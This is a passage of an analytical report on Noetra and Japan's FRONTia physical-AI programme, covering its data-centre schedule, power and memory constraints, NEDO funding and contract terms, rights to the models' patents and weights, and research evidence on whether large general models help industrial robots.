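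The work before construction may matter more. Yuki Nishizaki, the engineer in charge of construction at Tomakomai, said in SoftBank's *Building for the AI Era* (February 2026) that a data centre of that scale typically takes about five years from concept to completion. SoftBank had been planning since about 2023, and Nishizaki still called the schedule very tight. Noetra, founded in the first half of 2026, is allowing two and a half years at most.

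Noetra could also run into problems like those SoftBank had at Tomakomai. Hokkaido was short of building workers, so SoftBank's staff went from one construction firm to the next trying to persuade them to take the job, and appointed contractors earlier than usual. They bought backup batteries and generators ready-made in containers to save time on site. METI's subsidy brought inspections, document checks and rules for tracking equipment, which another SoftBank planner, Ryuichi Sugimoto, said took more work than people might expect. Noetra also depends on public money, so it should expect similar paperwork. But its investors include the builders Kajima and Daiwa House, which might help it find labour.

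As of early December 2026, neither Noetra nor the government is known to have officially named a site, a builder or a grid connection. DC Hub's *Noetra consortium Japan*, a commercial listing, gives the address only as "Japan". In July, Tu called Foxconn a likely infrastructure partner.

If the chips are going into SoftBank's building in Sakai, as some reports say, that would explain the short schedule. SoftBank would already have the building, which probably has a large power supply because it was a display factory. *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports* (Tanishk, 2025) gave the site's planned capacity as 150 megawatts, close to Noetra's 140. Sharp, the factory's former owner, is an investor in Noetra, and Foxconn controls Sharp.

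But Noetra would then use almost all of that capacity, and SoftBank said in August that its own data centres were mainly for its own services. It described Noetra's GPUs as part of computing infrastructure that the government will own. This makes the reports less certain than they sound, though it doesn't rule Sakai out, because the government could still put its computers in SoftBank's building or SoftBank could expand the site.

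Sakai also shows that converting a factory can be slow. In March 2025, Nikkei expected SoftBank's centre to start work in 2026. By November, SoftBank was forecasting only about ¥0.9 billion of spending on AI data centres over the following six months, according to its *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025). Management attributed the low figure to timing and said that larger investments would follow. But ¥0.9 billion would pay for very little of a 150-megawatt data centre, so most of the work was evidently still ahead.

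Fourteen months is realistic if the building already exists and has power. It would probably be too short for an empty plot, unless somebody quietly began preparing the site before Noetra won the tender.

### Electricity

Getting a new grid connection could easily take longer than building the data centre. A site that draws 140 megawatts usually needs its own high-voltage line and substation, and the utility may have to strengthen the network behind them. Around Inzai, the crowded data-centre district east of Tokyo, developers have spoken of waiting five to ten years for a large new connection. Utilities can connect customers much sooner in places with spare capacity, often left by a closed factory.

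If Noetra's site needs major grid work, the June 2028 date is believable only if someone applied for that work long before April 2027. An announced power agreement would therefore be better evidence of progress than a groundbreaking ceremony.

Japan is also trying to spread out its data centres. クラウド Watch's *AI時代のデータセンター地域分散を実現へ、IT、電気、大学など12組織が共同実証* (2026) reports that 12 organisations, including SoftBank, Fujitsu, the University of Tokyo and the parent company of Tokyo's electric utility, have been testing since August how to shift computing work between regions. This could suit small jobs, which can run wherever there is spare electricity. But Noetra's largest training runs need thousands of GPUs side by side, and no second site in Japan is likely to have that many. Engineers could instead pause a run for a few hours when the grid is short of power and resume from a saved copy, which might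 make a utility more willing to connect the site early.

### Memory chips

The memory shortage threatens the budget as much as the schedule. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, a fast stacked memory, so the whole order needs about 7.9 million gigabytes. Each of Nvidia's Vera CPUs can also take up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory that phones also use. If Noetra fills all 13,750 CPUs, they will need as much LPDDR5X as 1.7 million phones with 12 gigabytes each.

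Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the world's HBM, and they also make most of the ordinary memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so growing demand for AI chips reduces the supply of ordinary memory. New factories take years to build. In August SoftBank's managers warned that sharply rising memory prices could make some phones more expensive.

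Noetra has some protection from memory shortages because it is buying complete racks, and Nvidia secures high-bandwidth memory for its own products well in advance. That protection does not cover the ordinary memory and storage in the rest of the data centre, and it does not prevent price increases. The reported rise in the project's cost to ¥1.8 trillion was partly due to memory prices. If the budget stays fixed, Noetra may have to order fewer racks or spread the purchase over several years.

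TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* (2026) predicted that the centre would open in phases, since Rubin was only due to enter volume production in the second half of 2026. A phased opening would do limited harm. A quarter of the machine, about 95 racks, could train a trillion-parameter model in weeks, so Noetra would benefit more from getting those racks on time than from getting all 382 a year late.

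### Where Rubin will stand in 2028

By June 2028 Rubin will be nearly two years old. Nvidia's March 2025 schedule puts the release of Rubin Ultra, a larger version, in the second half of 2027 and that of Feynman, the next generation, in 2028. If Nvidia keeps to that schedule, Noetra will open with chips that are one release behind and will soon be two behind.

Performance per watt is the usual way to compare racks for a site with a fixed power supply, because the site can do more work only if each watt does more. Nvidia presented Rubin Ultra as a 600-kilowatt rack with 5,000 petaflops in FP8, or about 8.3 petaflops per kilowatt. A Rubin rack has 1,260 petaflops and probably draws between 180 and 230 kilowatts, which gives 5.5 to 7 petaflops per kilowatt. Rubin Ultra would be roughly 20 to 50 per cent more efficient, though Nvidia could still change its design. Most of the newer rack's extra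 speed comes from having more silicon.

At the top of that range, a run that would take Noetra nearly ten days could take a competitor with Rubin Ultra and the same 140 megawatts about six, and use a third less electricity. If the data centre drew its full 140 megawatts all year at an assumed ¥20 per kilowatt-hour, its power bill would be about ¥25 billion, of which around ¥8 billion would be due to the older chips' lower efficiency. That is small compared with the cost of the racks alone, which should exceed ¥300 billion, so falling one generation behind would be a minor problem. The gap would widen, though, each time Nvidia released a chip that Noetra didn't buy.

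Older chips also have an advantage. Engineers elsewhere will have spent almost two years finding the faults in Rubin racks and their software, which will help a young company with a tight schedule.

Noetra could also add newer racks later if the site has power to spare. If the Rubin racks and their supporting equipment use 114 megawatts, as estimated earlier, the remaining 26 megawatts could run about 33 Rubin Ultra racks and increase the machine's FP8 speed by a third. The builders would have to decide before construction starts to design floors, cooling and power feeds for racks that draw more than twice as much power as today's.

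### Computing until June 2028

The joint release doesn't name the "Japan-based providers" whose computers Noetra will use until the data centre opens. It isn't known how many GPUs Noetra has rented or at what price.

SoftBank is the most likely source of computing power, because it has promised to provide AI infrastructure. In July 2025 SoftBank (2025) announced that its platform had passed 10,000 GPUs, including more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with a combined speed of 13.7 exaflops. That figure matches the chips' 16-bit speeds, and on that measure the platform is about an eighth as fast as Noetra's planned machine. SoftBank (2025) added a liquid-cooled system of GB200 racks that December. But SoftBank also rents these systems to other customers and trains its own Sarashina models on them, so Noetra is unlikely to get the whole platform.

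There are other possible sources of computing power. AIST could offer time on ABCI 3.0. In April 2025, the cloud company SAKURA internet agreed with KDDI and another provider, Highreso, to work out how to use one another's GPUs when demand rises (SAKURA internet, 2025). w.media's *Ubitus partners with Maizuru City, Kyoto to launch AI data center project* describes another METI-subsidised site, which the cloud company Ubitus aims to mostly finish in 2027.

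This should be enough for the language model due by March 2027. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters, the size Preferred Networks has already trained, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Noetra could do this in a little over two months in 16-bit arithmetic, using a quarter of SoftBank's 10,000 GPUs at the usual 30 per cent utilisation. A dense trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 20 times as many operations, which would take nearly four years on the same number of GPUs.

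The model for images, video and sound is planned for fiscal 2028 and has the tighter deadline. If the data centre opens in June 2028, Noetra will have about nine months to train the model there before the fiscal year ends. A six-month delay would leave three months, just enough for the final training run but not for many of the experiments that usually come first. Noetra would have to run those experiments on rented GPUs, which it would be sensible to reserve before knowing whether the data centre will be late.

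## Who pays, who owns the models and who may use them

Most of the money for the project is planned but not yet approved. The fiscal 2026 state budget contains ¥387.3 billion for the FRONTia Project. The government would have to approve the other ¥613 billion or so of the planned ¥1 trillion year by year until fiscal 2030, and The Next Web rightly described the full amount as a maximum that the government has not committed to spending.

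### The state's share

The programme's first-year funding takes up 77 per cent of the government's AI budget for fiscal 2026, leaving about ¥115 billion for everything else. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts that budget at ¥502.7 billion, up from ¥196.9 billion the year before. JIPDEC's *令和8年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026), the record of a seminar on METI's digital policies, describes a longer commitment of more than ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and semiconductors over seven years to fiscal 2030. FRONTia could take about a tenth of that.

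The money comes from the government's special account for energy measures. Press reports trace it to green transition bonds, which, according to Finance Ministry budget notes, the government will repay from future carbon-pricing revenue. Those notes put the AI model under a separate heading for AI and chips. But METI's budget table has a line for green-transition spending "excluding" AI and semiconductors, which suggests officials count the AI money as green spending too. If so, companies with high emissions will eventually repay much of the cost, probably including Nippon Steel and the power generator JERA, both investors in Noetra.

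Noetra will not receive all of the ¥387.3 billion that Jiji Press described as aid for the project. METI passes the money to NEDO, which commissions the work. In its call for proposals, NEDO capped each proposal at ¥383.4 billion for fiscal 2026. It hasn't explained the ¥3.9 billion difference, which is about 1 per cent of the budget, but the money could cover its running costs and the separate studies of technology, policy and markets described in its basic plan. The ¥383.4 billion also has to cover AIST's research, and no split between AIST and Noetra is publicly known. A METI slide from April gives the budget as ¥378.299 billion, which is probably a typing error for ¥387.299 billion.

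On 31 August, METI requested a record ¥7.8 trillion for fiscal 2027, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026). The closest available figure for FRONTia is the ¥1,434.2 billion that Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* reports for physical AI, chip production and other purposes combined. The total request is about 2.5 times the previous year's, partly because Prime Minister Takaichi wants ministries to include in their initial requests money they used to seek in supplementary budgets.

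METI didn't specify an amount for AI and chips in its request the previous year either. The ¥387.3 billion became public only in late December 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget*, so the next figure may come out around the end of 2026. Under the ¥1 trillion plan, the remaining four years would average about ¥153 billion each. A much larger allocation might mean the government had accepted part of the reported rise in the project's cost to ¥1.8 trillion.

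### The investors' share

It is unclear how much the 44 investors have paid. The founders' reported stakes are percentages of an unknown total, so they don't help to work out the amount. METI intends to measure how much related private investment the project attracts in fiscal 2026, 2028 and 2030, but as of its April slides it had not yet set a target for any of those years.

The investors may not need to pay much, because NEDO is commissioning the work. Japanese agencies normally pay the full allowable cost of research they commission, whereas a subsidy usually covers only part of it. But if the project costs ¥1.8 trillion, it will need another ¥800 billion, which neither the government nor the investors are known to have promised.

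### What the data centre might cost

As of early December 2026, there is no known published price for the data centre. Press reports give a figure of ¥1.8 trillion for the whole project, without a breakdown.

TechSpot cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that a Rubin GPU costs roughly $55,000 in large orders. For the whole order, that gives

27,500 × $55,000 = $1.51 billion,

or about ¥244 billion at ¥161 to the dollar. This covers only the GPUs. The table gives a rough estimate for the complete data centre.

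| Item | Assumption | Cost (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 382 racks, including the GPUs | $5 million to $7 million each | 307–431 |
| Network between racks, and storage | A fifth of the price of the racks | 61–86 |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $10 million to $15 million a megawatt | 225–338 |
| Electricity, June 2028 to March 2031 | Full power at ¥20 per kilowatt-hour | About 70 |
| Total | | About 660–925 |

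The rack prices are industry estimates, and the rest are assumptions. The building is the least certain item, because a converted factory would cost much less than a new data centre and Noetra might rent one. Even so, the data centre could plausibly take two-thirds or more of the ¥1 trillion. At the top of the range, it would leave only about ¥75 billion to cover five years of salaries, rented GPUs, data and all of AIST's research.

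The first year's ceiling of ¥383.4 billion is close to the likely price of the racks. That may be why the ceiling is so high, although construction won't start that year.

### A contract that ends before the opening

NEDO's contract terms cover construction work, machines that Noetra buys or rents, wages, electricity and the use of other companies' computers. Noetra can normally add 10 per cent for overheads, which could come to as much as ¥35 billion of the first year's ceiling. If Noetra rents GPUs from SoftBank before 2028, SoftBank could be both a shareholder in Noetra and a supplier paid with NEDO's money.

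The first contract ends in March 2028, before the data centre's planned opening, and NEDO generally accepts only costs that Noetra has both incurred and paid within the contract period. Noetra couldn't charge a rack that arrived in April 2028 to the first contract unless NEDO extended it. Noetra would therefore have to take delivery of most of the racks within a year of starting construction, or place orders that rely partly on a contract it doesn't yet have. NEDO presumably intends to renew, since the programme runs to March 2031, but Nvidia may want a firmer commitment before it reserves the chips.

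NEDO can cut the budget or stop the work at any point, and the Diet still has to approve the money for fiscal 2027. The Next Web's report that the first two years of funding are "locked" is therefore too strong.

According to METI's April slides, officials and experts will check the project's progress every quarter. Every six months, the experts will also judge whether the results justify the investment. Their approval is needed both to request the next year's budget and to release the money. METI intends to publish the outcomes, apart from confidential details.

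The fiscal 2026 reviews are the most valuable because they come before construction. If the experts stopped the project then, the state could save most of the cost of the data centre. Once NEDO had paid for 382 racks, stopping would save only salaries, electricity and future purchases. But by March 2027 the experts will have at most one language model to judge, trained on borrowed computers. A good result would show that Noetra can train a model but would be weak evidence that robots need a machine this large.

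### The green conditions

Because the programme is supposed to help Japan cut its emissions, NEDO attached environmental conditions to the contract. A large emitter has to set a 2030 emissions target, publish its emissions every year after an outside check and, if it misses the target, either buy carbon credits or explain itself. From fiscal 2026 it also has to join a government-backed scheme for reporting emissions.

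These rules probably don't apply to Noetra. They apply in full only to companies that emitted at least 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in fiscal 2022, before Noetra existed. Smaller emitters can submit other measures of their own. But if the data centre drew a constant 140 megawatts from a grid as carbon-intensive as Japan's is today, it would cause about 500,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

Other conditions apply to companies of any size. Noetra has to set a target for how much its work will reduce emissions, measure the reduction, and report it when METI asks. It also has to adopt a board-approved plan for competing abroad and take steps to recruit staff, such as raising wages.

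METI hopes the programme will help cut emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. It based this figure on International Energy Agency estimates of how much AI could reduce emissions, which it applied to Japan's industry, transport and buildings. The figure therefore covers all AI, including foreign models, and doesn't show how much Noetra's models would contribute. They would need to deliver only about 1 per cent of the cut to offset the data centre's own emissions, but nobody has shown that they will.

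### Who would own the machines

NEDO would own the GPUs if Noetra bought them under the commission. Under the call's rules, NEDO owns any equipment that a company buys or makes for the work if it costs at least ¥500,000 and has a legal service life of a year or more. A Rubin rack costs more than ¥500 million. This fits SoftBank's description in August of computing infrastructure that the government will own.

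Universities and national research institutes are exempt, so AIST would normally keep the equipment it buys. It is less clear who would own the building. If NEDO pays to construct one, the same rule would probably apply. If Noetra rents space in SoftBank's factory in Sakai, SoftBank would keep the building and NEDO would own the computers inside it. NEDO would not own rented GPUs or anything Noetra bought with its investors' money.

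Under NEDO's rules, Noetra would order and run the machine, but the state would be left with the racks if the project failed or the chips lost their value. That makes the facility closer to "a government buying hardware" than The Next Web suggested when it distinguished the two and noted that the difference affects who carries the risk.

The programme ends in March 2031, when the racks will have been in use for less than three years. NEDO and Noetra have to agree before then on what happens to them. The machine could be sold to Noetra, moved to AIST or opened to paying users, and the investors' chances of a return depend a good deal on the choice.

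### Who would own the results

Japanese agencies usually let contractors keep the patents on research the agencies fund. The rule comes from Article 17 of Japan's Industrial Technology Enhancement Act, which is modelled on the American Bayh-Dole Act. NEDO (2015) explains that Japan introduced it in 1999 to give developers more reason to put their results to use. AMED (2026), Japan's medical research agency, lists four conditions: the contractor must report its inventions promptly, give the state a free licence when the public interest requires one, license others if it leaves an invention unused, and get approval before transferring the rights.

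This rule also applies in the Exploratory Track. The track's special terms change the accounting but not the ownership, so AIST and its partners can keep their patents.

NEDO suspended the rule in the Development Track because it wants many Japanese companies to use the model as shared infrastructure, without one company controlling it. Under terms NEDO adopted on 15 May, Noetra must transfer its patents to NEDO free of charge, along with the copyright in software, databases, manuals and anything meant for licensing to others. Noetra applies for each patent in its own name, and NEDO takes it over after registration and pays the costs. To use the results commercially, Noetra must then ask NEDO for a licence.

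The terms cover only what Noetra creates under the commission. Preferred Networks would keep the rights to its existing PLaMo code, and a manufacturer that supplied machine records would keep its rights to them. But if Noetra arranged the records into a database that qualified for copyright, NEDO would own that copyright.

The terms don't mention weights by name. It is unsettled in Japanese law whether copyright covers weights, because a computer calculates them rather than a person writing them. If it doesn't, they would probably count as know-how, which passes to NEDO only after NEDO consults Noetra and formally designates it. Ownership of the weights, the project's most valuable product, is therefore less certain than ownership of its other products, although NEDO could settle it with a single notice.

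The same discovery could also have different owners depending on which track it came from. Okanohara, for example, has a post in both. If Okanohara's team found a better way to train a model on touch data under Noetra's contract, the patent would go to NEDO. If the work fell under the other contract, the patent could stay with AIST or a university, and Noetra might need a licence to use the method in its own model.

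### The exclusive licence

NEDO's terms allow for a monopoly despite state ownership. Noetra can apply for a "priority" licence, which the terms define as exclusive, or name another company to receive it. The licence normally lasts five years, but NEDO can extend it if the holder needs longer to recover its investment. Noetra could, for example, nominate Honda, one of its shareholders, to receive the licence for a method of controlling vehicles. That would give Honda a kind of reward that the public plans otherwise lack.

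An applicant for an exclusive licence must show that its plan would benefit the national economy and that it has the skill and money to carry it out. NEDO can refuse if it gives reasons. It would very likely refuse an exclusive licence for the main model, because exclusivity would defeat the purpose of sharing the model. An exclusive licence for a narrower invention, such as a way to compress the model for a small computer, would be easier to justify.

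Read literally, the licensing rules could also prevent NEDO from licensing the weights to other companies during the project, which is when it has promised to release them. While Noetra can still apply for a priority licence, NEDO may not license the work to anyone else, except companies that already have permission. For copyright and know-how, that period lasts until Noetra submits its report on the results. NEDO and Noetra could probably resolve the conflict in a separate agreement, but none is publicly known.

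### What "open" would allow

Nvidia has said Noetra will develop "open multimodal foundation models", a term that usually means anyone in the world can download the weights. In its summary of the winning proposal, however, NEDO promises only that Noetra will release the weights "within Japan" and manage the release to serve the public interest and Japanese competitiveness. METI expects at least one such model every fiscal year.

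Nvidia may be using "open" loosely, since it too promises access only to domestic developers. As of early December, Noetra is not known to have published a licence. The table shows what each reading would probably allow, assuming the licence permits commercial use.

| Action | Open to everyone | Released only within Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Okuma downloads the model and adapts it to its own machines | Yes | Yes, perhaps after registering |
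| A German competitor does the same | Yes | No |
| Okuma sells a machine abroad with the adapted model inside | Yes | Only if the licence allows exports in products |
| A Japanese start-up sells its adapted model to a foreign company | Yes | Probably not |
| A user posts the weights online | Yes | No |

The domestic reading is more likely, because NEDO will control most of the rights and the programme exists to help Japanese industry. But it can't be too strict, because the government wants Japan to have 30 per cent of the world market for AI robots, and a robot that works without an internet connection has to carry a copy of the model. If Okuma could use Noetra's model only in machines it sold at home, it would have little reason to build the model into its products. NEDO lists expansion abroad among the programme's goals, so it presumably intends to allow such exports.

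Every exported machine would then contain weights that its owner might extract. Okuma could encrypt the weights, or keep the model on a server in Japan that the machine connects to. But a factory in Texas would then depend on that server, and its managers could worry about a shutdown just as Tamba worries about foreign AI in Japan.

The phrase "within Japan" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to where a company operates or to its nationality. Micron, an American company, could use the model at its memory chip plant in Hiroshima only under the first reading, and Honda could use it at its car plant in Ohio only under the second. NEDO's call refers to Japanese developers and users but doesn't define who qualifies as Japanese.

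Japanese export law could restrict a transfer abroad even if the licence allowed it. A company needs METI's permission to send certain sensitive technologies abroad, and to send others if they might have a military use. The rules also cover sharing technology by email, through training or with some foreign researchers living in Japan, so they could affect AIST's work with Oxford and Cambridge. There is no known ruling on whether the rules would cover Noetra's weights. Japanese law generally exempts technology that is already public, so releasing the weights to everyone could be legally simpler than a managed release to approved companies.

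A domestic licence would protect Japanese companies from foreign competitors only while the weights stayed secret. If hundreds of companies had copies, one of them would probably leak the model eventually. The licence would still restrict exporters that followed its terms, so a robot maker that sells most of its machines abroad might choose Nvidia's open models instead.

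## What Noetra plans to build, and whether it would make robots more capable

Noetra plans to build models in three stages, and only the last is specifically for machines that act in the physical world. Starting in fiscal 2026, it aims to build a reasoning model that is strong in Japanese. By fiscal 2028 it wants an "omni-modal" model that handles text, images, video and audio together. By fiscal 2030 it hopes to reach what it calls "Real-world Native AI", which would also understand physical properties and the layout of a space.

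As of early December 2026, Noetra is not known to have released any model. 台灣產經新聞網 gives fiscal 2026 for the first release, while Stan gives fiscal 2027 and wrote in July that the model was more than a year away. Noetra itself says only that it will build the model "in phases" and release its models in stages. METI expects at least one open model every fiscal year, which favours the earlier date.

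### Targets without numbers

NEDO has set two technical targets. By March 2029, it wants a model that can recognise and reason about text, images, video and sound, and generate training data for smaller models. By March 2031, the model should also reason about real spaces and the physical properties of the objects in them.

Neither target contains a number. NEDO expects to use existing benchmarks for knowledge, logic and multimodal reasoning, but it considers none of the multimodal ones established enough to fix in advance. A NEDO committee and METI's governing board will therefore revise the measures every year. Annual revision is sensible because a benchmark chosen in 2026 would probably be useless by 2031. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Noetra has succeeded or the committee has made the measures easier to meet.

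The bigger gap is that neither target requires a robot to perform a task. Noetra could meet both with a model that is very good at answering questions about factory videos. METI and NEDO are stricter in their separate ¥24 billion grant scheme for robot models. Under the rules NEDO presented in May, applicants must set a numerical goal, such as a percentage of the best existing performance, and test their robot in the kind of workplace where it will be used.

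### The team and the research areas

Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026. Yoshihisa Ijiri of its strategy office told a July workshop that it would first hire many of them, train them, and then assign them to four departments. According to GENIAC, the departments will handle language models, omni-modal models, world models (which predict how a scene will change) and strategic research.

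None of the four departments is for robot control. In METI's scheme, Noetra supplies a general model, and other developers, including AIRoA and the companies that receive the grants, build robot models on top of it. Noetra could build a good general model and still have little effect on robots if these developers preferred another base model.

AIST's Exploratory Track is more closely related to robotics. It has five research areas, two of them led by professors at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

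| Research area | Director | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Principle discovery and efficiency | Daisuke Okanohara, Noetra | Understand how models work, and let them keep learning from limited data |
| Vision and 3D | Yoshihisa Ijiri, Noetra | Generate physically consistent images and video, and model how people handle objects |
| Speech and audio | Shinji Watanabe, Carnegie Mellon | Cover speech, background sound, music and signals from the body |
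| Robotics and digital twins | Yukiyasu Domae, AIST | Build robot models that work with people, move between robot types and adapt to change |
| Agents | Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon | Coordinate many agents, and infer needs that people haven't stated |

### One bin of brackets

Suppose a robot arm has to pick jumbled, oily steel brackets out of a bin and put them one by one into a press. A conventional system compares the camera image with a stored 3D drawing of the bracket and calculates a grip. This can work very well, but engineers usually have to set it up again for each new part.

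A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes from the image to the movement in one learned step:

next movements = π(camera images, instruction, joint positions)

Here π is the trained model, usually called the policy. In OpenVLA, an open robot model from 2024, each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 steps so that a language model could produce movements the way it produces words. They trained the model on recordings of robots performing tasks until its movements matched the recorded ones.

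A general model like Noetra's would be the starting point for this training. It would have learned from images and text to tell a bracket from its shadow, and to connect the words "the one on top" with part of a picture. It would not have learned how hard to squeeze oily steel, and cameras often can't detect when a part begins to slip. NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／触覚‐動作統合に基づく環境適応型フィジカルAIの研究開発」公募説明資料* (2026), a briefing on a separate touch-sensing project, lists slipping, misalignment and differences between materials as reasons robots can't work reliably by sight alone. That project has up to ¥10 billion over five years, and its developers must pass their results to Noetra's programme.

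A very large model would also be too slow to control the arm directly. The American humanoid maker Figure AI solved this in its 2025 Helix system by using two models. One with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and one with 80 million adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Noetra's model could do the slower job, or help train a smaller model to do it.

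A world model would help the robot in a different way, by predicting what an action will cause:

next state = f(current state, action)

Before reaching into the bin, the robot could predict the results of 20 possible grips and choose one that lifts a single bracket without dragging out two more. It would carry out the first part of the movement, look again and repeat the process. It wouldn't need a demonstration of that exact grip. But if the model were wrong about the friction between oily brackets, the robot would choose badly. The last stage of the programme, according to NEDO's outline of the winning proposal, is a "world foundation model" of this type. Nvidia already has several generations of them. Briski (2026) presented the latest, Cosmos 3.5, along with other open models in October in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*.

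The factory could also use the general model to produce synthetic training data before the robot handles any brackets. The model would generate videos of a robot hand picking brackets in different light and from different bins. A smaller model would then estimate which movements could have produced each video, and engineers would add the videos and movements to the training data. Nvidia researchers tried this in 2025 in a project called DreamGen. Their humanoid robot performed 22 new behaviours, although people had operated it by remote control only to pick up objects and put them down. The risk is again that the model gets the physics wrong. If the brackets in the videos slide in a way that real steel doesn't, the robot will learn the wrong grip.

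### What the experiments found

Robot experiments are slow, so many researchers run only 10 or 20 trials of each task. A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 80 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The studies below ran at least 1,000 trials on real robots, although they divided these among many tasks and models.

The best evidence that a large general model helps is fairly old. In 2023 Google DeepMind and more than 20 partner institutions pooled recordings from 22 types of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. In one test, a robot attempted skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in its own. A model with 55 billion parameters succeeded 27 per cent of the time when trained without the other robots' recordings, and 76 per cent of the time with them. Model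 size also mattered when a robot already had plenty of its own data. A model with 35 million parameters did worse after training on the pooled recordings, while the 55-billion-parameter model improved.

The same researchers also trained a 5-billion-parameter model without first training it on web images and text. It failed almost completely, while an otherwise similar model with that general training succeeded in 44 per cent of the new-skill trials. This strongly supports starting from a general model, but it is weaker evidence about transfer to new robots, because every robot in the tests had also contributed training data. A factory using an arm that wasn't in the training data would normally have to record some new demonstrations.

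Getting a robot to work in a new place is a separate problem. In a 2025 study with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing found that success in unfamiliar rooms rose steadily with the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. Adding more demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at pouring water and at positioning a computer mouse.

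That is impressive for an afternoon's work but not good enough for a factory. A robot that picks one bracket every ten seconds makes 2,880 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At a 90 per cent success rate, it would fail 288 times.

Lin's team also found that a larger vision component made the robot more successful, but a larger component for generating movements did not. If this holds more widely, a model like Noetra's should help robots understand what they see more than it helps them move.

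In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute ran an unusually careful comparison of robot models trained on many tasks with models trained on only one. It trained the broad models on about 1,700 hours of robot data, then tested them in 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The people running the real trials didn't know which model they were testing. After further training on a particular task, the broad models beat the single-task ones, and they needed only a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task. Their performance also rose smoothly as the researchers added more varied data. Without the further training, however, they were not consistently better than the single-task models. Okuma or Kawasaki would therefore probably need to adapt Noetra's model to each job before it worked well.

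Synthetic data has a clearer limit. Adam Wei and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota institute, taught a robot to push a T-shaped block into position using a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. They tested more than 50 versions of the robot's model in over 1,000 real trials, and another 250 versions in over 50,000 simulated trials. Simulated data helped a lot when real data was scarce, but the benefit levelled off until the researchers added more real demonstrations. Making the simulated physics more accurate seemed to matter more than making the images more realistic. This suggests that good measurements of oily steel would be more useful for the brackets than a convincing video generator.

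### Whether to buy the computing first

These experiments support building on a good general model, but they provide little evidence about whether it needs a trillion parameters, because the largest model tested had 55 billion. Generalist AI, an American start-up, reported in November 2025 that its models with about 1 billion parameters stopped learning from new robot data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. But it tested models only up to about 10 billion parameters, and it measured the trend mainly by how well the models predicted recorded movements rather than by their success on real robots. Noetra could train models of these sizes on a small part of its planned data centre.

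Critics of a computing-first plan can argue that robot data is scarcer than computing power. Language-model developers could train on the internet's text, but there is no comparable record of how hard to grip objects. NEDO's May briefing describes a circular problem in which developers need data from real workplaces to make robots useful, but can't collect it until workplaces install the robots.

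Japan also starts behind in collecting data. Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of real manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would take less than four days to add the 5,000 hours that Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc are recording together.

Recording 300,000 hours from robots and 3 million from hand-held devices, in line with the guess by AIRoA's technology chief, would cost less than one might expect. Suppose an hour of robot recording costs ¥10,000, including the operator and the equipment, and an hour with a hand-held device costs ¥5,000. Then

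300,000 × ¥10,000 + 3,000,000 × ¥5,000 = ¥18 billion.

That is about the price of 20 of Noetra's 382 racks. The hourly costs are assumptions, but even if the real costs were five times as high, the data would cost less than a third as much as the racks, so money is probably not the main obstacle. If Lin's results apply to factories, a robot would learn much less from 2,000 hours at one bin of brackets than from 20 hours at each of 100 different bins. Somebody would have to persuade the owners of those 100 bins to take part.

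The usual reply is that a large general model can learn more from scarce robot data. The Toyota results support this, as does V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in June 2025. Meta trained it first on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Although the training data included no recordings from the two laboratories where Meta tested it, the model guided robot arms to pick up a cup and put it elsewhere in 16 of 20 trials, and to do the same with a box in 13 of 20. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in just five of 20 trials. It also needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is much too slow for a press line. Still, 62 hours is very little robot video, and the model learned nearly everything else from ordinary video, using a lot of computing.

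In a message to the FRONTia launch in July 2026, Yann LeCun called physical AI the field's next major challenge (GENIAC, 2026). LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released V-JEPA 2, but had left to co-found AMI Labs by the time of the launch.

The reply is a good argument for having a general model, but a weaker one for Noetra training its own, because a robot developer can get the same saving from a foreign open model. It also leaves open how much to spend on computing before the robot data exists. GPUs lose value every year, while good recordings of friction and touch should stay useful for several generations of models. The evidence therefore favours collecting varied data now, training small robot models on rented computers, and buying the last racks only when tests show that larger models make robots more successful. Noetra's plan to begin with language on borrowed machines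 fits this approach fairly well, though a single order for 27,500 GPUs fits it less well.

METI's expectations for robots are modest. Its roadmap starts with eight relatively simple types of work, including inspection, carrying, cleaning and handling, and leaves work that needs dexterous fingers until about 2030 or later. In the May briefing, officials gave an example in which fixed rules handle 20 per cent of tasks, a VLA handles 60 per cent, and people operate the robot remotely for the remaining 20 per cent. A model that cut the remote share to 10 per cent would halve the number of operators needed, so even a moderate improvement could be valuable.

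### Testing machines that work near people

Domae's group at AIST wants robots to work alongside people. A robot that drops a bracket there could injure someone, whereas behind a fence it would only waste time.

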